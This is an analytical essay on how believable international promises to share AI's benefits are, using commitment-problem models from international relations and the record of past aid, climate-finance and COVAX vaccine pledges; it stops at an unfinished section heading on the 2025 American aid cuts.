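# Credibility of promises to share AI benefits with non-leading states

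## What is promised, and when a promise is believable

International AI benefit sharing means giving other countries chips and skills, access to AI systems, or some of the money made from AI. The United States leads in building the most advanced systems, with China some way behind. Every other country, rich or poor, depends on foreign suppliers for the best AI. Governments and companies in the two leading states have promised that the rest of the world will benefit too, and the non-leading states must judge how far to rely on those promises.

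One of the best-known promises is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Under the charter's first principle, "Broadly distributed benefits", the company commits to use any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter specifies no sum or date that a finance ministry could budget for, no list of recipients, and no body to which a country could complain.

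The company's wording has also changed over the years. In filings from 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The charter does not include the word "evenly". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five newer principles, with "democratization" first and "universal prosperity" third. Under the fifth, "adaptability", he wrote that the company must be ready to update its positions and would be open about when and why its principles changed. About six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said one of the company's three main goals was to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". None of this is evidence of bad faith, and Altman said he was quite confident universal prosperity would stay important. Still, a country planning around the promise would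 prefer the company to have less room to revise it.

### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts possible offers by what a leading state or company would share.

One way to share the benefits of AI is to share the resources that go into it: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. In 2024, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi for local entrepreneurs, as part of a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya.

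A leading state can share access to finished AI systems through an ordinary application, through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's machines), or by letting people download the model itself. Governments can subsidise this access. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues put the cost of computing for a single Google model, Gemini Ultra, at $191 million.

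Or it can share money, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global fund. The best-known scheme of this kind, the Windfall Clause, is still a proposal. Under it, AI companies would pledge in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

A leading state could deliver any of these in full and still leave the recipient little better off. Chips are of limited use without engineers, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Price also matters, since in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

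Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that promises to share AI benefits are unnecessary, because markets already spread AI quickly. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times. That may well be enough for everyday uses. The doubts about promises concern what markets do not supply on their own, such as a share of the profits, scarce chips, or models that a company or government holds back for security reasons.

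### Why leaders promise, and what they ask in return

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to gain technological self-determination, meaning the capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own needs. Leading states also have a strategic motive, which is to win markets and allies, get help enforcing export controls, and bring other countries under common safety rules.

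The strategic motive for sharing was easy to see in 2026. In June, China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). The next month, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, and President Xi Jinping called for fair global access to AI (Lim and Lim, 2026, *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum*). Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare benefit sharing under such conditions to foreign aid used in soft-power rivalry, and warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency. Rivalry gives a leading state a selfish reason to be generous, which a sceptical recipient may trust more than goodwill,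 but that reason lasts only as long as the rivalry.

Strategic offers are usually part of an exchange. A leading state might ask a country to adopt safety standards, or to cut back its own AI programme, in return for later benefits. Suppose the country would give up something worth 10 to it for benefits worth 40. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of delivery is above one in four. But Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around the benefits and then loses them could end up more vulnerable and dependent than before. If that loss would do a further 10 of damage, the chance of delivery has to exceed two in five. The numbers are invented, but they show that a recipient doesn't need certainty, and that it needs more confidence when misplaced trust would do more harm.

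A moral claim to the benefits would not settle whether a promise to share them is believable, because a state can fail to provide what it owes, or reliably share what it does not owe when sharing suits it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the opportunity to benefit. It bases this claim on human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where a person is born, the shared body of knowledge behind every invention, and the injustice of global economic rules. It leaves open how the benefits would reach people. Recognising a right does not ensure that it is fulfilled. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognised a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits in 1948, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh still call it somewhat neglected.

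### Sharing benefits and sharing power

How much trust an offer requires depends on what is offered. The main distinction, drawn in Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), is between benefit sharing and power sharing. Benefit sharing, such as aid or monitored use of a model, does not much alter the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power sharing shifts that balance more substantially. Justen's examples include a veto over key decisions about the most advanced AI, offensive military technology, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without permission. Justen calls the boundary fuzzy because a large enough irrevocable gift of money begins to look like power sharing.

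The distinction between sharing benefits and sharing control matters because a large request may require offering more than benefits. Justen imagines the United States asking China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might fear that the United States would later break the agreement, keep complete control of a powerful technology and give China little in return for stopping. More aid would not remove that fear, but a real share of control over the technology might.

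Justen adds two properties that determine how much credibility an offer needs. Tangibility is how easily the recipient can tell that it has received the benefit, and revocability is how easily the giver can take it back. His examples are cash, API access and a place under the American nuclear umbrella. The same properties apply to cloud computing and model weights.

| Offer | Can the recipient tell that it has the benefit? | Can the giver take it back? |
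|---|---|---|
| Cash already paid | Yes | With difficulty |
| Use of a model through an API | In part; the giver may supply an older or slower model | Yes, at any time |
| Computing power in the giver's cloud | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of model weights | Yes, by running the model | Practically never |
| Military protection | Not for certain until an attack comes | Yes, by staying out of the war |

The entry for cash applies only to money that has already arrived. A pledge to pay every year until 2040 is a series of separate payments, and the giver can stop before any of them. Much of what companies and governments now promise is likewise money or access to be provided over time.

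Offers that the giver cannot take back need the least trust, but a leading state also has the most reason to refuse them. Its reluctance is partly self-interest and partly concern for safety. Dennis and colleagues note that once dangerous capabilities have spread widely, recalling them can become practically impossible. But if a company can withdraw a hazardous model, it or its government can also use that power to put pressure on a country that has come to depend on the model. No design lets the leader withdraw a model and frees the recipient from all worry about such pressure.

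### What makes a commitment credible

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume illustrated the basic difficulty with an example of two farmers (explained in course notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche*, 2023). One farmer's crop is ready today, his neighbour's will be ready tomorrow, and each harvest takes two people. If the neighbour helps today, the first farmer will have his grain in the barn by tomorrow and nothing to gain from helping in return. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both crops suffer. The first farmer may be sincere when he promises to help, but the promise falls due after he has what he wanted. He has a reason to keep it if he will need help again next year, and a stronger one if he leaves his plough with the neighbour overnight as security.

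Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and call it credible when the other side believes the promiser will keep it. Game theory sets a stricter condition, that the other side believes this because keeping the promise will be the rational choice when the time comes. Patell and Guest observe that governments may believe a promise that fails this condition. A country can therefore wrongly trust or wrongly doubt a promise.

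A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because, when it falls due, keeping it will be in his interest or breaking it will be impossible. The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, takes these two reasons from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. Ulysses is an example of the second, because he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

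North's main case is a ruler who would collect more if his subjects produced more, and who therefore promises to let them keep part of the extra. The subjects fear that he will seize everything once they are rich. To reassure them, he can arrange things so that keeping the promise stays in his interest, or he can give them rights and coercive power that he cannot take back. Justen would call the second option power sharing, and North's ruler chooses it only when he has no other way to get richer. North also stresses that confiscation is more attractive to a ruler who is short of money because of a war, or who does not expect to last, than to one who expects a long reign.

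For AI benefits, a non-leading state can turn all this into four questions about any offer.

1. Will the leader still want to pay? Rewards and penalties that matter to it today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.
2. Will its next government want to pay? An election can replace a sincere government with one that never liked the deal, and a company can change its managers or its investors.
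3. Can anyone compel it? Courts enforce contracts inside a country, but Dennis and colleagues note that commitments between countries often lack strong enforcement, and that recipients have watched rich states miss their foreign aid target for decades.
4. Can it withdraw the benefit? Even a leader that has started to deliver may be able to stop.

An offer can be believable without a good answer to all four questions. If a leading state has already handed over something valuable that it cannot take back, its later wishes, and those of its next government, matter much less. If a leader can cut off the benefit and no one can force it to continue, the benefit lasts only as long as the leader wants to provide it. This would be true of OpenAI's "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth if it ran on the company's own servers, as ChatGPT does. A country that reorganised its schools and clinics around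 it would depend on the goodwill of OpenAI's management and of every American government with the power to restrict the service.

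## Why the leader's reason to pay can disappear

Suppose a leading state earns 100 a year from AI and promises 5% of that income to other countries. If it stops paying, those countries can together cost it 8 a year, perhaps by taxing its AI companies or buying from a rival. Paying 5 is cheaper than losing 8, so the leader pays even if it isn't generous.

Then AI improves and the leader's income rises tenfold to 1,000 a year, so the 5% it promised is now 50. If the other countries can still take away only 8, the leader gains 42 a year by defaulting, and a leader that cares only about its income will stop paying. It may have been sincere when it made the promise. Its reason to pay disappears once its income passes 160, because 5% of any higher income is more than 8.

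The leader would have kept paying under different terms. A fixed payment of 5 a year is less than a loss of 8, whatever the leader's income. The leader would also keep paying a 5% share if the penalty grew with its income.

| Promise and penalty | Leader earns 100 | Leader earns 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% share; penalty fixed at 8 | Owes 5, would lose 8: pays | Owes 50, would lose 8: stops |
| Fixed payment of 5; penalty fixed at 8 | Owes 5, would lose 8: pays | Owes 5, would lose 8: pays |
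| 5% share; penalty of 8% of income | Owes 5, would lose 8: pays | Owes 50, would lose 80: pays |

The fixed payment of 5 is safer but much less generous, because the recipients get no share of the leader's growth. Once the leader's income reaches 1,000, the payment is only half of one percent of it. The leader also has a reason to pay only while the penalty for not paying stays above 5, and AI could shrink that penalty by letting the leader make at home what it used to buy abroad. A tax on the leader's foreign AI sales might keep pace with its income, but only while the leader earns a steady share of that income abroad.

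### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they worked out its logic by studying war. War is wasteful, so two governments that could foresee the likely result would both do better to agree on a similar division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave two reasons they may still fail to agree. Governments bluff about their strength and resolve, and no court or police force can hold a state to an agreement it will later have reason to break. The second problem remains even when both sides know everything about each other.

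Fearon's model has a rising state and a declining one. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every period after that. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would rather concede than fight over. It may promise today to ask for less, but nothing will hold it to that tomorrow. The most it can do to make up for this is to demand nothing at all in the first period. Even that is not enough to prevent war if

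δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the cost of war to the declining state, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. Roughly, the declining state fights now if it expects to lose a lot of power, cares about the future and can bear the cost of war.

The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. Fearon's example is July 1914, when the growth of Russia's army alarmed German leaders. Russia might have liked to reassure them by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing, because greater strength would have drawn Russia into a more aggressive policy whatever its overall motives. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

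The commitment problem arises in Fearon's model even though motives never change. A government that changes its mind or loses an election also creates a type shift problem.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the most a state can credibly promise is what it has minus what it could keep by breaking the promise. The leader with an income of 100 can keep 92 by defaulting, so it can credibly promise at most 8. With an income of 1,000 it can keep 992, so the limit is still 8, now less than 1% of its income. The other countries might bargain for part of what they are owed, since the leader would rather pay 7 than lose 8, but they will not get 50.

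A low limit on what the leader will pay can prevent a deal that would have suited everyone. Suppose the other countries must close AI programmes worth 20 a year to them in return for their 5%, and could not rebuild them in time to matter. The exchange is well worth making for 50 a year, but not for 8. Countries that expect to receive only 8 will keep their programmes, even if the leader would gladly have paid the full 50 under an enforceable contract.

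Powell also shows that bargaining breaks down only when power shifts far and fast enough. Within one period, what one side can secure alone has to rise by more than the surplus both sides gain by agreeing. For example, if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both states care a great deal about the future, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points. In benefit sharing, the equivalent would be the leader's income outgrowing the penalty before anyone can revise the terms. If AI income grew slowly, the recipients could collect for some years and ask for better guarantees while they still had something to bargain with.

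### Bargaining experiments

Most research finds that repeated dealings help people cooperate, because anyone who cheats can be punished later. Fearon's model implies the opposite when one side is about to become stronger, because a longer future means the other side spends more time in the weaker position. Tingley tested this with 72 university student volunteers in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011).

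A computer paired the participants anonymously. One player proposed how to divide a dollar, and the other accepted or refused. A refusal cost each of them 20 cents and set off a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% after that. The chance that the game continued after each round was 30% for half the participants and 70% for the other half.

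With these numbers, Fearon's condition for conflict holds easily in the long-future version (0.19 against 0.018) and fails in the short-future one (−0.09 against 0.098). So the second player should refuse every first-round offer when the future is long and accept any offer of at least 73 cents when it is short.

After some practice, participants refused 63% of first-round offers in the long-future version and 51% in the short-future one. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08, one-sided). The gap was clearer among offers of at least half the dollar (61% versus 45%) and statistically strongest among offers of 70 cents or more. Tingley mentions one other experiment, run independently and based on a different model, that also found more bargaining failures when the future was longer.

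The direction of the effect fits the theory better than the acceptance rates do. Participants accepted more than a third of the offers they should always have refused under the theory. In the short-future version, proposers offered only 63 cents on average, so some refusals there were sensible responses to low offers.

Tingley leaves open whether students behave like political leaders. The students played alone for an average of about $20 each, while a government has advisers, a legislature and years to think. The experiment shows how people respond when they expect to become weaker, but it did not test whether a pledge or a treaty would have reassured them, because proposers had no way to make a promise. For benefit sharing, it mainly shows that ordinary people can anticipate this kind of problem and that some act on it, and foreign ministries can presumably anticipate it too.

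### From promises not to attack to promises to share

The power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe is this commitment problem applied to AI. They study promises not to attack adversaries that might otherwise strike before the United States became too strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that this danger is significant. Neither work is about unpaid dividends, so parts of the argument may not apply to promises to share.

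Their point about incentives applies here because the example's penalty of 8 falls from 8% of the leader's income to less than 1%.

One common remedy is to build a track record, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States do so by making and keeping commitments to share AI benefits before the stakes rise. This would create the offices and habits that sharing requires. But at an income of 100, a selfish leader and a generous one both pay, because they would lose more by defaulting. Recipients couldn't learn from ten years of such payments which kind of leader they were dealing with. Payments made when the leader had little to lose by defaulting are better evidence, but there may be none until it is too late to use them.

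Reputation has a similar weakness. States usually hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if the injured side can respond later. Patell and Guest warn that a state with overwhelming power might stop caring how others deal with it. They expect that a ruined reputation would still do such a state some harm, since ruling by fear may be less attractive than prospering among willing partners, but they doubt this would be enough by itself to make it keep its promises.

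A promise to share should in one respect be easier to secure than a promise not to attack. A state that breaks it gains only the money it owed, so a penalty of 60 would be enough to deter a state from withholding a payment of 50. Breaking a promise not to attack might give a state control over its rivals, and there may be no penalty large enough to outweigh that.

It is hard to find a state that can punish the leader for breaking a promise to share. The adversaries that Patell and Guest discuss can threaten war, which gives the United States a strong reason to reassure them. Kenya can't, and no country is likely to fight over a late payment. Defaults on sharing can also be gradual. A state can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, and everyone will notice if it attacks. Sharing requires action year after year, so the leader can delay a payment or supply an older model without giving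 the recipients a clear moment to retaliate.

### A bargain made before anyone has won

A state may have a better reason to promise to share AI's benefits before it knows whether it will lead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having all of them.

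This depends on the first units of income being worth more than the last. Suppose the prize is the 1,000 a year from the earlier example, and one state has a 20% chance of winning it. The gamble brings in 200 on average, so a state that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 200. But if the value of income is its square root, the sure 200 is worth 14.1 and the gamble only 6.3. The favourite also gains from insuring against a loss, because a sure 800 is worth 28.3 to it and an 80% chance of 1,000 is worth 25.3.

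Once the race is over, the winner no longer needs the insurance. If the favourite wins, it owes 200 a year and has no material reason to pay if the loser can impose a loss of only 8. If the outsider wins, it owes 800. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share power. They call making such commitments credible very challenging, and suggest that AI itself might help. The agreement needs something like a court that can collect from the winner, set up while neither side knows who will win.

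The bargain attracts states that might build superintelligence first, because each gives up part of its possible winnings in exchange for part of the others'. Most countries have no chance of building it first, so they have nothing to exchange. The United States and China could insure each other completely without sharing anything with other countries.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites in the nineteenth century solved a similar problem by giving up some of their power. The elites faced a threat of revolution from the poor. They could have promised to redistribute their wealth, but the poor had no reason to believe them, because once the threat faded, the rich would still be writing the tax laws. The elites instead extended the vote, which gave poorer citizens a lasting say over taxes. Powell finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's model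 and in models of civil war and war between states.

Non-leading states resemble the poor in that story if their bargaining power will shrink from now on as the leader pulls ahead. They would then do better to ask for votes or assets today than for a percentage later. But the elites gave way because they could have lost everything in a revolution, and few non-leading states can threaten the leader with a loss that large. The new voters also lived under a government that could collect the taxes they voted for, and the United States and China have no such government above them. So the comparison suggests that the leader has much more reason to share power with countries that can do it serious harm today than with countries that cannot.

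### Would sharing be cheap for a very rich leader?

An optimist can reply that a leader with ten times the income will hardly notice what it gives away. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly that leaders who understood how large the gains might be would care more about managing AI well and less about securing a slightly bigger share.

Whether a payment gets easier to bear as the leader grows richer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Under this assumption, giving up 5% of income lowers well-being by 0.051 whether income falls from 100 to 95 or from 1,000 to 950, so a 5% share is no easier to bear for a richer leader. A fixed payment of 5 does get easier to bear, because at an income of 1,000 it lowers well-being by only 0.005, about a tenth as much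 as at an income of 100.

The optimist's reply is stronger if the value of extra money falls faster with income than it does under logarithmic well-being. Economists measure how fast it falls with an index of risk aversion, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people's index is above 1 and that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. At 1.4, giving up 5% hurts about 60% less at an income of 1,000 than at 100.

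Even then, the leader in the example stops paying, because it would rather lose 8 than 50, however little it minds either loss. Minding the loss less can make a difference only if the leader also has a reason to pay that isn't about money, such as pride in keeping its word, and that reason outweighs what it gains by defaulting. On the logarithmic scale, the loss from paying is 0.051 at either income, while the loss from defaulting is 0.083 at an income of 100 and only 0.008 at 1,000. So pride has to make up a gap at 1,000 that did not exist at 100. If money loses its value faster as income grows, the same gap opens, but it shrinks again once the leader becomes much richer.

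States also probably don't run out of things to buy as people do. A family whose income rises tenfold may have little left that it wants, but a government that fears a rival can always buy more chips and weapons, and it may see anything it gives away as something it could have used to stay ahead. Rivalry can make a leader generous when it is competing for allies, but it also makes large payments to countries that can offer nothing in return harder to defend at home. The "cheap for the rich" argument is therefore most convincing for modest fixed sums from a leader that feels secure, and it gives little reason to expect a leader to pay a percentage of its AI income in the middle of a race.

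### What if no state gains a decisive advantage?

Much of the writing on this subject assumes that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get the outcomes it wants and hold that position indefinitely. If no state does, other countries will keep some power to punish a leader that breaks its promise, and the problem may be smaller than it is in the models.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a lead is coming. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even a decisive military advantage would require superintelligence to produce a sudden leap in military strength and to undermine rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leap would have to be sudden because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects. If AI spread through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, they expect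 that other states could roughly keep up. Patell and Guest also say it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage is possible.

Uncertainty on this point helps the leader make its promise believable. Suppose the countries that would give up programmes worth 20 a year expect to receive 50 a year if their power to punish the leader keeps pace with its income, and 8 if it doesn't. On average, they gain from the deal if they put the chance of keeping pace above two in seven. A temporary lead would also help, because a leader that expects its rivals to catch up in ten years has reason to avoid making enemies of them now.

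*Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that other states may also refuse an agreement they would otherwise want if they believe the United States could soon break its commitments with little or no consequence, even if they are wrong. A leader that boasts about its coming dominance therefore makes other states less likely to trust its promises.

A promise to share can fail long before any state dominates the world. China's nuclear weapons may protect China from conquest for as long as they work, but they will not make the leader send Kenya an overdue payment. Whether a country receives its 5% depends on whether anyone can impose a loss on the leader larger than the amount owed. In the example, the leader stopped having a reason to pay when its income reached 160. It was then 60% richer than before and still had rivals it could not defeat.

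## Pledges of money that depend on each year's budget

A government can fail to keep a promise to share money even if it grows no richer or stronger, since it may lose an election or prefer to spend the money on something else. Rich countries have been promising money to poorer ones for more than sixty years, and a finance ministry can look at how those promises turned out when deciding whether to trust an offer of money from AI.

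### From announcement to payment

Suppose an American president promises other countries $10 billion a year for ten years, funded by taxes on AI companies. Officials first have to decide what counts towards the $10 billion. If loans count in full, or if officials can relabel existing aid, the government can reach the figure without giving up much money. The president then has to ask Congress for the funds. Congress generally approves foreign aid one year at a time, so it would have to approve the money ten times. After each vote, an agency has to sign contracts and pay the bills, but a president may still freeze spending that Congress has approved, as happened in 2025.

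Recipients can rarely sue a donor that fails to pay what it pledged, although donors have made a few legally binding pledges, such as those behind the bonds that pay for some vaccines.

Ten years also include at least two presidential elections. If each had a one-in-three chance of bringing in a president who ended the payments, the recipient would have only a 44% chance of receiving all ten. Patell and Guest call this kind of risk the type shift problem. A state's "type" is the characteristics that outsiders can't observe, in this case how much it wants to share. The standard models of how states reassure one another assume that a state's type never changes, but new people take office, and those already there change their minds. A generous first payment may therefore be little evidence of how much the next government will want to share, even if it is good evidence about the current one.

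The type shift problem can end payments even when the leader's income and the penalty for defaulting stay the same. The leader with an income of 100 paid 5 because defaulting would have cost it 8. A successor whose voters resented the payments might regard sending 5 abroad as a loss of 10, which is more than the penalty, so it would stop paying. Patell and Guest add that the two problems can make each other worse, since rivals may expect a government's aims to become more aggressive as it gets closer to dominance.

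### The 0.7% target

The oldest large pledge still in use is the United Nations target that rich countries give 0.7% of national income in aid. *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*, from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, traces the target to 1958. That year the World Council of Churches suggested that 1% of rich countries' income should flow to poor ones. That figure included private investment, which governments can't control, so economists worked out a separate target for government money. In 1969 a commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, proposed 0.7% by 1975 and no later than 1980.

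Clemens and Moss (2005) show in *Ghost of 0.7%* that the 0.7% target was a compromise over what seemed politically feasible. When they applied the method of the early 1960s to the economy of their own time, they got a target of 0.01% for aid to the poorest countries. So 0.7% is a poor guide to what those countries need, but it is still a way to check whether governments keep their promises.

Rich countries' pledges to give 0.7% of national income in aid were weaker than many people think. Under the 1970 UN resolution, each rich country would "exert its best efforts" to reach 0.7% by the middle of the decade (quoted in Development Initiatives, *0.7% aid target*). The United States stated that it did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables. Less than two weeks after the vote, a British minister told Parliament that his government did not accept a separate target for official aid (Hansard,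 1970). Clemens and Moss found that up to 2005 no government had agreed in a UN forum to reach 0.7%, though many had pledged to move towards it.

The difference between promising a result and promising only an effort is easy to miss. The official text accompanying Britain's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* describes the resolution as having "committed all economically advanced countries" to the target. A country that plans around a pledge needs to know which kind of promise the other side has made.

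A few donors did reach the 0.7% target. According to Devex's *The 0.7 percent club*, Sweden got there in 1974, the Netherlands in 1975, Norway in 1976 and Denmark in 1978. Luxembourg followed in 2000. Only four countries exceeded the target in 2025: Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%). According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the main donors together gave $174.3 billion that year, or 0.26% of their income. At 0.7% they would have given roughly $470 billion.

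Britain went further than most countries by writing the target into law. It first spent 0.7% of national income on aid in 2013, and the 2015 Act required ministers to keep meeting that target. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5%, although the Act was still in force. The Act's only remedy for a missed target is that a minister must explain it to Parliament, so the government faced only some embarrassment and a difficult debate for breaking the promise.

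### Gleneagles and the missing spreadsheet

In 2005 the G8, a group of seven rich democracies and Russia, met at Gleneagles in Scotland and promised to raise yearly aid to Africa by $25 billion by 2010. This promise looked much firmer because it had a sum and a date.

The G-8's pledge to increase aid had no schedule. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, in Project Syndicate's *The G-8's Broken Aid Promises*, recalled asking at a follow-up meeting for a table of planned increases by year, donor and recipient. Someone told him that the United States had insisted there be no spreadsheets. Without a schedule, a donor could postpone its increase until 2009 and still say it was on course, and an African government could not tell which donor was behind.

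The early totals were also hard to interpret. Donors reported $103.9 billion of aid to all countries in 2006, but the IMF's *Scaling up aid* notes that $19.2 billion of it was debt relief, notably for Iraq. Cancelling a debt can help a country a great deal, especially if the country was making payments on it, but it does not provide the same new money for clinics as a grant. Excluding debt relief, aid to sub-Saharan Africa did not grow that year.

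By 2010 Africa had received $11 billion of the promised $25 billion increase in aid. Aid to all countries had risen by $30 billion since 2005, which was $19 billion less than donors had promised, according to OECD figures reported by The Hindu. Donors therefore delivered about three-fifths of the overall increase but less than half of Africa's. Devex's *Donors missed 2010 aid targets* quotes the OECD's explanation that several of the donors that mattered most to Africa had performed badly. A group's pledge is less reliable for a country that depends on the members least likely to keep it.

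Some of the $30 billion might have come without the Gleneagles summit, but the pledge may also have helped campaigners and aid ministers win budget arguments at home. Recipients would have been too pessimistic if they had expected nothing from it.

### A hundred billion dollars for the climate

At the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, rich countries committed to "a goal of mobilizing jointly USD 100 billion dollars a year by 2020", a text that the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, has analysed. The commitment was joint, so no country owed a particular share, and the word "mobilizing" let countries count private investment as well as their own money.

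Developed countries missed their $100 billion climate finance goal in 2020, with $83.3 billion, and in 2021, with $89.6 billion. They passed it two years late, with $115.9 billion in 2022. The official total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

The total includes grants and loans from governments, the rich countries' share of lending by development banks, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. Loans usually count at face value, so a government that lends $100 million at a commercial rate and is repaid with interest is credited with $100 million of climate finance. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the charity Oxfam, estimates what donors gave up. It counts only the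 gift element in each loan and reduces the value of projects in which climate was a secondary aim.

| What counts as climate finance | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Official total | $136.7 billion |
| Official total without private investment | $106.2 billion |
| Kowalzig and colleagues' estimate of donors' effort | $32.5–44.5 billion |

Kowalzig and colleagues do not dispute the OECD's arithmetic. Governments never agreed on a definition, so the official total and the much lower estimate can both be defended. A loan at a commercial rate may also be useful to a country that no bank would lend to. But if rich countries promised to make a sacrifice, most of the official total does not count toward that promise.

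Critics also deduct money that donors moved from other aid. The Copenhagen text referred to "new and additional" resources, again without defining the phrase. A Center for Global Development analysis, published in Carbon Brief's *Rich countries met $100bn climate finance goal by relabelling existing aid*, found that about $27 billion of the $94.2 billion increase in public climate funds over the two decades to 2022 came from existing development aid. In an earlier paper for the same think tank, Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi estimated that almost half was not additional, and noted that the United States had championed the goal in 2009 without adding any money. CARE International's *World's richest countries top-up climate finance with funds diverted from world's poorest* found that only Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden had consistently paid climate money on top of their aid.

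A government could just as easily relabel an export loan for data centre equipment, a free chatbot trial or an old computer-training programme as "AI benefits". If the pledge did not fix a baseline, recipients could receive the whole promised sum and have no more money than before.

The next climate goal has some of the same weaknesses. It calls for at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead", but Kowalzig and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how much of it those countries owe.

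### Vaccines that came late

Late delivery can do as much damage as a shortfall. COVAX, an international scheme set up in 2020, was meant to buy Covid-19 vaccines for both rich and poor countries. Rich countries bought most of the early supply for themselves, so COVAX came to rely on their promises to donate doses.

By the end of 2021, the United States had delivered 43% of the doses it had pledged to COVAX, France 37%, Canada 31% and Britain 22% (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022, *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*). Belgium, Denmark and Sweden delivered what they had promised for the year. Some of the other pledges ran until the middle of 2022, so these percentages are not final. COVAX as a whole delivered 910 million doses in 2021, against an original target of two billion. Donors were only partly to blame for the shortfall, because India had also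 banned exports by COVAX's main supplier.

The timing of the donations suggests that donor countries put their own populations first. By late August, they had shipped only about 10% of nearly 900 million committed doses, as Devex's *The EU promised 200M vaccine doses. How many has it delivered?* reported. More than half of the year's donations to COVAX came in the last six weeks of the year, after donor countries had largely met their own adults' demand for two doses. Two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months of shelf life left, which made vaccination campaigns hard to plan. By 2022 COVAX had a surplus, partly because it had accepted so many donations (RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts*, 2025).

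Donors shared vaccines when they no longer needed them. This didn't require a change of government, and most donors could say they were still keeping their word. A leading state that had promised scarce AI chips could do the same by serving its own companies first and sending the chips when a better generation was on sale.

### The American cuts of 2025

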